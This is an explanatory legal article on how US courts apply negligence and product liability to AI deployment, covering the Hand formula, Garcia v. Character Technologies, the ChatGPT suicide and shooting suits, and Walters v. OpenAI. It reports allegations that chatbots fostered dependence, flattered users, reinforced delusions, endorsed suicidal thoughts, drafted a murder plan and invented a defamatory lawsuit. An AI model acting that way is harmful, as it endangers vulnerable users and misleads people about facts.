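# Which negligence standards courts apply to AI deployment decisions

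## What does a court ask when it decides whether someone was negligent?

Negligence is liability for harm that a person or organisation causes by failing to take the care a reasonable actor would have taken. It is a branch of tort law, the rules on compensation for wrongful injury. In the United States those rules are mostly state law, and judges rather than legislatures made most of them. They apply to artificial intelligence without any new statute, which AI companies did not always realise. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, recalled a conference in Palo Alto after ChatGPT's release where he and a few other tort scholars had to tell AI companies that they could already be sued. Plaintiffs have since sued over chatbots, driver-assistance software, recommendation algorithms and automated decisions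 about people, and judges are deciding these cases with rules that earlier judges developed in disputes over things like haystacks and tugboats.

The plaintiff, the person who sues, must prove that four things are more likely true than not: duty, breach, causation and damage. In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys a triage model, software that ranks patients by urgency based on what a nurse types at the emergency desk. A woman of 58 comes in with nausea and jaw pain. The model ranks her low, she waits five hours, and a heart attack that doctors could have treated on arrival does permanent damage. She sues the hospital.

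### Duty, breach, causation and damage

A duty of care is the legal obligation to take care towards a given person or group. The judge decides whether a duty exists before the two sides argue about carelessness, and usually finds that it does. *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, a student handout from Lewis & Clark Law School, tells readers to assume a duty unless a special rule removes it. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, takes the same position in its Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of case law that American courts often follow. Under section 7, which *New Duty and Causation Analysis* reproduces, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care, and a court may withhold the duty only in exceptional classes of case. The hospital clearly owes the woman a duty because it admitted her as a patient. The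 company that built the model never met her, so it takes more argument to show that it owes her one.

Breach is conduct that falls below the standard of care, the level of care a court expects of the defendant. Jurors normally decide whether a breach occurred. The patient's lawyers need to point to something the hospital did or failed to do, such as turning on the model without testing it on records of the hospital's past patients, or ignoring nurses who complained that the rankings looked wrong. The model's mistake about her is not in itself a breach.

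To establish causation, the injured person must show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the breach, and that the link between them is close enough, which generally means that a careful person could have foreseen harm of that kind. Bryan Choi, a law professor who favours negligence as the framework for AI, suggests in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that the use of an AI system will often be enough to establish but-for causation, as when a fully autonomous car drives into a barrier. Use alone does not seem to be enough in the triage case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) ties the test to the breach, so the patient would have to prove that testing on past records would have exposed the fault, that the hospital would have acted on it, that a nurse would then have seen her sooner, and that earlier treatment would have saved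 the heart muscle. If she cannot prove every step, the hospital wins, however careless it was. Choi himself expects hard disputes when a developer argues that more safety work would not have prevented the injury.

The hospital might also argue that the model's behaviour was so unpredictable that it broke the chain of causation. Choi considers this defence weak. The exact manner of an injury does not matter if its general nature was foreseeable, and the most obvious way a triage model can fail is by ranking a patient wrongly.

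Damage means an injury of a kind that courts compensate. Bodily harm and property damage qualify. Lost profits alone usually do not, and emotional distress without physical injury often fails too. A patient whom the model misranked but who was not harmed has no negligence claim, since careless conduct without injury is a matter for regulators. A plaintiff who wins recovers compensation, including for pain and suffering. Punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant, require conduct worse than ordinary carelessness.

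### How much care is enough?

By default, a court asks whether the defendant acted as a reasonable person would have. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, trace this test to *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837. Menlove had built a hayrick near his neighbours' buildings. They warned him repeatedly that it might catch fire, but he believed it would not, and it burned. His sincere belief was no defence, because the test was what a person of ordinary prudence would have done. Choi applies this to AI and concludes that an unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert must both know what a reasonably prudent modeller would know, and that ignorance of a common technique excuses neither.

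Courts hold doctors and lawyers to a professional standard instead of ordinary reasonableness. The Congressional Research Service primer describes a doctor's duty as stricter because it requires the skill that prevails in the medical community, which a plaintiff ordinarily needs an expert witness to establish. The professional standard is more lenient in another respect. A jury can find an ordinary business negligent for doing what all its competitors do, whereas a doctor who follows an accepted practice has generally met the standard, even if only a minority of doctors follow that practice. Choi argues that this customary standard may suit AI developers better than reasonableness, since their methods change fast and nobody has agreed on the right ones. However, the professional standard mostly covers licensed occupations that discipline their own members, and software engineering is not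 one. Hurwitz and Lu draw a comparison with the sales representatives who advise surgeons on medical devices in operating theatres. These representatives have no medical licence, which counts against applying the professional standard, but they know the device better than the surgeon does, so a lesser standard also seems odd.

Both standards could apply in the triage case. The professional standard would apply to a physician who accepted the software's ranking without looking at the patient. The decision to buy the software and switch it on is more managerial than medical, so a court might well hold it to ordinary reasonable care.

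What reasonable care requires in a new situation is hard to say in the abstract, and the best-known attempt to give it a structure came from a sunken barge. On 4 January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker's propeller and sank. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have saved her, but the bargee, the man in charge of the barge, had left the evening before and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the federal appeals court that sits in New York, Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether his absence counted against the barge's owner. It depended, Hand wrote, on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is careless if

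B < P × L

Hand offered the algebra tentatively and used it to organise the facts, without putting any figures into it. A storm or a crowded harbour raises P, and B includes more than a wage, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that, in that harbour during those weeks of wartime traffic, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours unless there was an excuse for the absence.

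With figures it works like this. Suppose the triage model's vendor has sold it to several hundred hospitals, and there is a 1% chance that a hidden fault will do $1 billion of harm to patients. A $2 million test before release would cut that chance to 0.5%. The test therefore saves, in expectation,

(0.01 − 0.005) × $1,000,000,000 = $5,000,000

which is more than the $2 million it costs, so skipping it is unreasonable. The probability that belongs in the sum is the reduction the test would bring. Multiplying the whole 1% by the loss gives $10 million, and on that figure a company would look careless for skipping a $7 million test that saves only $5 million. The calculation also shows where the lawyers would fight. The test is worth its price if it cuts the chance by more than 0.2 percentage points, and before the accident nobody may have known whether it would. The vendor would add that delay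 is part of the burden, if the model gets other patients treated sooner. (For losses far beyond what any company could pay, the formula has further troubles.) Jurors seldom hear any of this as algebra. Judges normally instruct them on the reasonable person and leave the weighing to them.

A defendant can be negligent even if nobody else in its industry takes the precaution. Judge Learned Hand explained why in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Norfolk to New York sailed past the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater and lost a barge each in a gale. Four other tows had taken shelter there, partly because of radio forecasts. The owner of the two tugs had not supplied radios, and the masters' own sets did not work. Hand wrote that custom was usually good evidence of prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting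 new devices, and "Courts must in the end say what is required."

Those sentences go further than the case needed. Hurwitz and Lu say the industry's custom was to sail without radios, but Hand wrote that there was "no custom at all", since one line equipped its tugs and the others left the matter to their crews. He also stressed that a suitable set was cheap, and reasonably reliable if the crew maintained it. This helps to reconcile the case with Choi's view that a reasonable AI modeller need not adopt cutting-edge research. The radio resembles a safety method that a few laboratories run routinely at low cost, not a promising technique from last month's paper. Hurwitz and Lu add that custom earns respect because it reflects accumulated experience, which a young industry has had little time to gather. In the 107 cases they reviewed, courts also rarely treated compliance with a published technical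 standard as decisive.

### Shared fault

The loss was divided in both of Hand's cases. In *Carroll Towing*, the barge's owner recovered in full for the collision damage, which the bargee could not have prevented, but bore a third of the damage from the sinking, which the bargee could have prevented. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the tugs' owner paid only half of the barge owner's loss because the barges were also unfit for the weather.

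Courts now call this comparative fault. The jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and the plaintiff's award falls by the plaintiff's own share. If the woman left her chest pain off the intake form, jurors might put 10% on her, 40% on the hospital and 50% on the vendor, and she would be awarded $900,000 for a $1 million loss. In many states, a plaintiff recovers nothing if they bear at least half the fault, or in some of them more than half. A few states still bar recovery for any fault at all. States also differ on whether the hospital must cover the vendor's half if the vendor cannot pay. The percentages matter a good deal in AI cases because there is nearly always a user, a deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use) and a developer to share the fault.

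### When the claim is about the product

The woman could also sue the vendor for selling a defective product. Product liability took its modern form in the 1960s, when courts adopted strict liability, which makes a defendant liable for harm without proof of carelessness. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) records that many states have limited recovery since the 1980s, but a commercial seller is still liable if a defect present at the time of sale caused the injury.

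How strict product liability is depends on the type of defect. Liability is strict for a manufacturing defect, where one item departs from its own design, so a manufacturer is liable even if its quality control is excellent. A design defect affects every unit, so there is no sound unit to compare with. Some courts ask whether the product was as safe as consumers expect. Others apply the risk-utility test and find a design defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The Restatement's version depends on whether a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced foreseeable risks. Weighing the cost of a safer design against the accidents it would prevent is very nearly Hand's formula. A claim for failure to warn typically depends on what the maker knew or should have known, which is also a question about care. Choi concludes that notions of reasonableness govern most of product liability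 today.

Design-defect claims still differ somewhat from negligence claims. In a design-defect case, the jury evaluates the product that was sold, and the plaintiff need not show which engineer or manager made a mistake. For this reason, Pennsylvania's highest court in *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023) kept evidence of compliance with industry standards out of a design-defect trial, as a distraction from the product itself. Geistfeld told Consumer Finance Monitor that this is why it matters whether software counts as a product or a service. A tangible product embodies its maker's safety decisions, so a jury can judge it separately from the maker's conduct, while a service is mostly conduct. Plaintiffs hurt by AI therefore tend to plead both theories and let the judge decide which apply.

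### The decision to release and the error that follows

Suppose a nurse had carelessly ranked the woman and sent her to the back of the queue. An employer is liable for negligence that its employees commit on the job, so the hospital would be liable even if it had hired and trained the nurse without fault. A model is not an employee, and courts have no settled standard of care for a model's own behaviour. If a model makes the same mistake, the patient has to trace it to a careless human decision, whether the vendor's to release the model, the hospital's to install it, or someone's to leave it running.

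Courts judge each decision by what the decision-maker knew or should have known at the time. Releasing the model in January may be reasonable given the test results available. If nurses at six hospitals have reported by April that it ranked heart attacks as indigestion, leaving it unchanged may be negligent, even though the software and its error rate are the same, because the reports have raised the estimate of P. Product liability handles this less easily because courts look for a defect at the time of sale, and vendors keep updating their models for years.

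If everyone decided carefully and the model still erred, negligence law leaves the loss with the patient. According to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, many tort scholars favour strict liability for commercial distributors instead, because opaque models make carelessness so hard to prove. The objection given there is that wider liability would make accident insurance much more expensive. Choi objects that strict liability draws out safety knowledge only from developers who have it and merely penalises the rest. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, keeps negligence as the main basis but urges courts to add a malfunction doctrine like the one in product liability, under which jurors may infer a defect from the way a product failed without identifying the flaw. Ramakrishnan and Geistfeld are the reporters, or lead drafters,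 of the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, which was still in draft when its advisers met in June 2026. Geistfeld describes one of its opening sections as placing the duty of reasonable care on whoever distributes, provides or releases a model.

### What each stage of a case proves

Most lawsuits over generative AI have either settled or not moved past the pleadings, so the stage at which a court ruled matters a great deal.

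| Stage | What the result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Motion to dismiss (in California state courts, a demurrer) | The judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. Denial means they would add up to a legal claim; if the judge grants the motion, they would not. | Whether any of the allegations is true |
| Summary judgment | The judge looks at the evidence. Denial means a reasonable jury could find for either side. A grant means no material fact is in dispute and one side wins. | After a denial, who is right |
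| Verdict | Jurors heard the evidence and found for one side under the judge's instructions. | The law for anyone else: a verdict binds only the parties, and the judge may reduce it or set it aside |
| Appeal | Higher judges decide whether the trial court made a legal error. Their published rulings bind the courts below them. | Mostly the facts, which appeal judges seldom reopen |
| Settlement | The parties preferred a deal to a decision. | Fault, which the defendant usually does not admit |
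| Regulator's consent order | A company promised a regulator to do, or stop doing, specified things. | Usually whether it broke the law, and always what a jury would have found |

Even a large jury verdict may reveal little about the standard of care, because jurors commonly answer a short list of questions (was the defendant negligent, did the negligence cause the harm, what percentage of fault) and give no reasons. Readers who want to know which missing precaution persuaded the jurors have to infer it from the trial evidence, or from the opinion the judge writes when the losing side asks to have the verdict thrown out.

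## Do AI developers owe a duty of care to the people their systems harm?

A jury decides whether a company took reasonable care only if a judge allows the claim to proceed. Like the vendor in the triage example, a chatbot company has usually never met the person harmed, and the harm often runs through a human act such as a suicide or a shooting, so its lawyers can argue that it owed that person no duty of care. They can also argue that a chatbot is a service, which would defeat the strict product liability claims, or that the First Amendment or Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects the chatbot's output. The First Amendment limits the power of government, including courts, to penalise speech, and Section 230 protects online services from liability for content supplied by others. A complete win under either of these two laws would end a case before the court considered how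 the company had tested its model.

Courts have issued few rulings on whether chatbot developers owe a duty of care to people who are physically injured. *Walters v. OpenAI*, which OpenAI won in Georgia in 2025, was about defamation. The ruling that has shaped the debate came from a trial judge at the pleading stage, in a case that later settled.

### Duty in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or professionals. He killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the app, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app, believed he was in love with one of its characters, and exchanged messages with that character moments before he died.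 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), so she had to assume that these allegations were true.

Garcia offered two grounds for a duty, and Conway accepted one. In Florida, a defendant is not liable for another person's suicide without a legal duty to prevent it. Custody can create this duty, as when a hospital confines a patient and can watch and restrain him. Garcia conceded that the company never had custody of her son, but argued that its control over an app aimed at minors was close enough. Conway rejected this argument because Garcia cited no legal authority for it.

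The plaintiff succeeded on a broader ground. Under *McCain v. Florida Power Corp* (1992), a duty arises when someone's activity "creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others", a "zone of risk", and they are in a position to control that risk. Conway applied this rule briefly, noting that the complaint repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew the dangers, and finding that releasing the app to the public had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. They therefore owed a duty to lessen the risk or to see that someone took sufficient precautions.

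On this reasoning, the duty attaches to the decision to release, whatever happened later in a particular conversation. That is close to the Restatement's presumption of a duty, and most developers would find it hard to avoid. Garcia's allegations about foreseeability were unusually strong. She alleged that in 2021 Google had refused to let Shazeer and De Freitas, then its engineers, release the conversational model LaMDA, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". A company without that history could have contested foreseeability more easily in 2023. By late 2026, with dozens of lawsuits on the public record, any developer's argument that nobody could have expected a chatbot to harm a vulnerable user looks weak.

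Most of the other claims survived too. Garcia could pursue failure to warn because she alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. Conway also allowed a claim of negligence per se, which treats violation of a safety statute as breach. That claim rested on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for a child, and neither side had properly argued whether a text conversation could count. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, since Garcia alleged no physical contact and the conduct was not directed at Garcia.

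### Product or service

Strict liability in Florida covers only products. On this point, Florida follows the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which lists examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair but does not define the term. Judges in other cases refused to treat ideas as products, rejecting claims over a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing and over the *Dungeons & Dragons* books. But in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida trial judge held that the ride-hailing app was a product after a plaintiff claimed that it had distracted the driver who hit him. The alleged defect was in the app, and the claim did not depend on any idea the app conveyed.

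Conway divided Garcia's complaint along the same line, treating Character.AI as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app but not for claims that arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia's complaints about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide concerned content. Her design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and had characters that stuttered and said "uhm" like people.

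Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* contrasts the ruling with courts' traditional hesitation to treat intangible goods as products. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats it as extending a federal judge's approach to social media features to chatbots.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, considers the line between design and content nonsensical. In a blog post, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that nobody can discuss a defect in such an app without discussing what the app does, and that design choices are themselves expression. He has a point about the reasoning, because Conway got from content to design by observing that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", which is true of almost any conversation on any app. His argument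 that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the Constitution forbids the government to require them, is weaker now. In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites.

The line between a product's design and its words is easier to draw for some features than for others. Jurors can decide whether an app should have checked users' ages without judging anything it wrote. A model's tendency to flatter is harder to classify because it comes from training choices, which look like design, but appears only in the model's words. Many of the suits against OpenAI depend on that tendency.

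A plaintiff who loses the argument that an app is a product can still claim negligence, and Conway's ruling on duty did not require the app to be a product.

### Speech and Section 230

The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim because users had a right to receive the chatbot's output. Conway agreed that the company could assert that right for its users, as a beer seller had once been allowed to do for its customers, but she declined to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech. The defendants had compared Character.AI to video games and social media feeds, which the First Amendment protects, but in her view they had not explained what it shared with them. Games are protected because they communicate ideas, and feeds because someone has made expressive choices about what to include. Conway drew on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where Justice Amy Coney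 Barrett asked in a concurrence whether a human being makes any such choice when a company leaves the decision to a large language model.

Goldman replies that strings of words are speech by definition, that the only real question is who the speaker is, and that a concurrence is not law. He also points to an Illinois ruling, *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which the judge relied on the First Amendment to reject claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls Conway's analysis cursory. Goldman and FIRE may well be right that an appeals court would treat the output as speech. But Conway postponed the question without holding that the output was unprotected, and the case settled before she returned to it.

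Her order does not address Section 230. The statute bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". That fits a website that hosts other people's posts, but a chatbot composes its replies, so its developer looks more like an author than a host. A developer could answer that the model works from the user's prompts and from text that other people wrote. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023 that generated text goes beyond selecting or arranging what others have written, but the Court did not decide the point.

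Where Section 230 applies, it can narrow a negligence case without ending it. In the social media litigation, a federal judge ruling on school districts' claims wrote that Section 230 and the First Amendment "impose a fairly significant limitation" on what plaintiffs could recover for, but still allowed negligence claims to proceed. The opinion is on FindLaw.

### The supplier behind the chatbot

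Google neither made nor distributed Character.AI, and it asked to be dismissed for that reason. Conway let Garcia proceed on two theories.

Under the first theory, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the finished product and the combination was defective. Conway wrote that it would not have been enough for Garcia to allege that Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had already made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and had supplied the specialised computing the app needed to run.

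Garcia's other theory was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it. Conway inferred from Google's internal research on LaMDA's dangers that Google may have known of the wrong. Google disputed that it had given substantial help, citing *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Twitter had not aided terrorists by letting them use a service open to everybody. Conway distinguished that case because Google's computing services were available only to sophisticated customers and Google had allegedly tailored them to this customer's needs.

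The ruling is narrower than Goldman suggests. Goldman thinks it could make any developer that licenses a model for use in someone else's app strictly liable for what the app does, but merely supplying a sound component is not enough. A developer that sells every customer the same access is in a better position than one that adapts a model for a client and helps install it, although large clients often want that help. Goldman's point about the evidence is stronger. On summary judgment, Google might have shown that it or Character Technologies had dealt with the 2021 concerns, which would have undercut the inference that Google knew of a defect.

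On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or show good cause to reopen, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the agreement included Character.AI's founders and that the defendants also settled four other cases. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) places the suits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and no other judge has to follow it.

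### The ChatGPT suits in California

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide for months. They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to launch ahead of Google. They also allege that its moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, but the company never cut off the conversations or alerted anyone.

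The allegation that OpenAI shortened its testing is relevant to breach, but it leaves the Raines with the causation problem from the triage example, because they would have to show that a longer test would have revealed this failure and that OpenAI would have fixed it. The flags are a harder problem for OpenAI. If its system had already picked out these messages, the Raines would only need to speculate about what the company could have done next, not about what a better test would have found.

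In its answer of November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused the death and blamed Adam's misuse of the product. It said its terms prohibit asking about self-harm, bypassing safeguards, and use by minors without a parent's consent. It also said that he had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His earlier suicidal thoughts and the referrals are evidence on causation. The argument from the terms is weaker, because misuse normally defeats a claim only if the defendant could not have foreseen it, and it is easy to foresee that a teenager might ignore the terms of service. Jurors might still assign part of the fault to him.

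On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped *Raine* with eleven other suits in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also known as JCCP 5431. Coordination puts the cases under one judge before trial but does not determine fault. The plaintiffs in seven of the suits requested it with OpenAI's support, while Matthew Raine and First County Bank, which is suing over a killing, opposed it. Murphy also stayed the cases, including further proceedings on pleading challenges, until a coordination judge was in place, so OpenAI could not use a demurrer in these cases in the meantime to test whether it owed a duty of care. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, from late 2026, describes the families as still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

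The lawyers who represented Garcia filed most of the twelve suits, and their petition draws on her case. They describe ChatGPT as a product that fosters dependence by remembering intimate details, imitating human mannerisms, heightening its flattery and being constantly available, and they say that OpenAI released it without reasonable testing or warnings. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. In October 2026 the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old, and it expects them to join the same proceeding.

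### The states sue over safety claims

Attorneys general have mostly avoided the duty question in their suits against OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was the first. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

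Under a claim like this, the court compares what the company told consumers with what it knew. A state need not show that OpenAI owed a duty to a particular victim, and it can leave the causes of any one death largely to the private suits. The cases still involve safety testing, because the states allege that OpenAI moved from one release to the next without enough testing and failed to give safety research the share of computing power it had pledged. Iowa adds a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. All nine suits are at the complaint stage, and the nine state judges may reach different answers on much the same allegations.

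*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that no system is perfect and that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rival products lack. In a negligence case, that would be an argument from industry custom. It would help OpenAI, but since *The T.J. Hooper*, being ahead of competitors has not been enough by itself to rule out negligence.

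### When the user harms someone else

Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine were themselves users of the product. A duty to someone whom a user attacked is harder to establish. Generally, nobody has to protect a stranger from a third person's violence. The California Supreme Court explained in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that a defendant that did not create the danger owes such protection only if it had a special relationship with the attacker or the victim.

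The best-known special relationship comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient at the university's hospital told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained the man at the psychologist's request but released him when he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they conclude, or should conclude by the standards of their profession, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the facts, that can mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps.

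A chatbot company resembles a therapist in some ways. People confide in its product, it holds a record of what they wrote, and the California petitioners allege that ChatGPT's design leads users to treat it as a therapist. But the company has not accepted its users as patients, and most of their conversations are never read by anyone trained to judge danger.

*Tarasoff* fits best where the user has fixed on one identifiable person. First County Bank represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself after ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced his paranoia. Soelberg's estate is suing OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco, in *Lyons v. OpenAI*. A woman using the name Jane Doe has sued over a ChatGPT user who she says stalked her. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* covers another complaint, which alleges that the chatbot encouraged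 a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a plan to murder him. The plaintiffs in these cases can also argue that ChatGPT helped create the danger, which may not require them to show a special relationship.

A woman suing in Florida alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 attack at Florida State University, a mass shooting with no single intended victim. OpenAI has moved to dismiss. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting. If the judge follows *McCain* as Conway did, the first argument may not settle the question of duty. Under *McCain*, duty depends on whether the activity creates a general risk, and what a defendant could foresee about one attacker belongs more naturally to causation.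 OpenAI could still win on causation. In the school districts' case, the judge in the FindLaw opinion rejected theories of injury that depended on unforeseeable acts by third parties.

The company's position is more difficult in the suits over Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, according to police, an 18-year-old shot her mother and stepbrother at home and then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, describes allegations that OpenAI flagged the shooter's conversations about gun violence in June 2025, that members of its safety team recommended contacting the police, and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The last claim comes from whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal,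 and no court has tested it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that teachers, students and a principal who were at the school sued in federal court in California on 2 September, alleging a "conscious decision" not to warn. The province sued on 21 September. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the total at 37 claims.

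The difference between the two shootings matters because so many people use ChatGPT, more than 700 million a week in August 2025 according to the California petitioners. Suppose one user in 10 million is planning an attack, and an automated screen catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users. Among 700 million users, the screen would find 63 of the 70 planners and flag about 70,000 innocent people, or more than 1,100 false alarms for each real one. A duty to report every flag would send the police a great many reports about harmless users and give everyone else a reason not to confide in ChatGPT. Judges weigh such burdens when deciding whether to recognise a duty.

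That objection is much weaker once trained staff have read the conversations and recommended a call. The burden is then one phone call about one person, and the people best placed to judge the danger have already done so. A court could therefore reject a general duty to monitor and still recognise a duty to act on what a company's reviewers conclude. However, such a rule would give companies a reason not to review flagged accounts. *Tarasoff* avoids this problem by also covering therapists who should have recognised the danger. It can do so because psychotherapy has professional standards for assessing patients, but there is no settled equivalent for reading chat logs.

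The plaintiffs would also have to prove that the police would have acted on a warning in June 2025 and that their action would have prevented an attack eight months later. OpenAI holds some of the evidence. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has complained that the company refused to give the province the chat history. If the suit survives a motion to dismiss, the province can ask the court to order OpenAI to produce the chat history.

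## What counts as reasonable care when a chatbot says something false?

A defamation case has led to a ruling on whether a chatbot developer took reasonable care, but the suits over suicides and shootings have not yet done so. Defamation is liability for a false statement that damages someone's reputation, and the plaintiff must normally prove that the defendant was at least negligent. In May 2025, in *Walters v. OpenAI*, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, granted summary judgment to OpenAI, partly because the plaintiff had no evidence that the company had been careless. Judges and tribunals in Canada, China and Germany have also ruled on false statements by automated systems, and disagree with Cason on some points.

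### The invented complaint against Mark Walters

On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, editor of the firearms website AmmoLand, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them correctly, according to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025). He then gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet, but after he tried the link twice more, it described a nonexistent lawsuit in which the foundation's founder accused Mark Walters, who hosts a nationally syndicated radio show on gun rights, of embezzling the foundation's money. ChatGPT also called Walters the foundation's treasurer, a post he had never held. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, learned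 within 90 minutes that the story was false.

Walters sued in June 2023. Cason refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 but gave no reasons in the Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), filed on 6 January, is Walters's argument, not a ruling. Cason's reasoning is therefore all in the order of 19 May 2025.

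### Why Walters lost

Cason gave three grounds, each sufficient to end the case. One was that the output was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as stating "actual facts". Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, he had seen repeated disclaimers, and the chatbot had told him it could not open the link. Cason also cited expert testimony that Riehl contributed to the false output through his prompting and by choosing to ignore the warnings, as Dori (2025) reports in *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*.

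This ground was open to dispute. According to Walters's brief, Riehl testified that he found the story "very convincing" and had begun to suspect Walters. He also testified that he did not believe ChatGPT's statement that it lacked internet access, because other replies suggested otherwise. On summary judgment a judge must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing the motion, so another judge might have left the question to a jury.

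Cason also held that Walters could not recover damages. Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual loss, and he had not asked OpenAI for a retraction, which he needed to do before claiming punitive damages. Courts sometimes presume damage to reputation without proof, but here that required "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding its truth.

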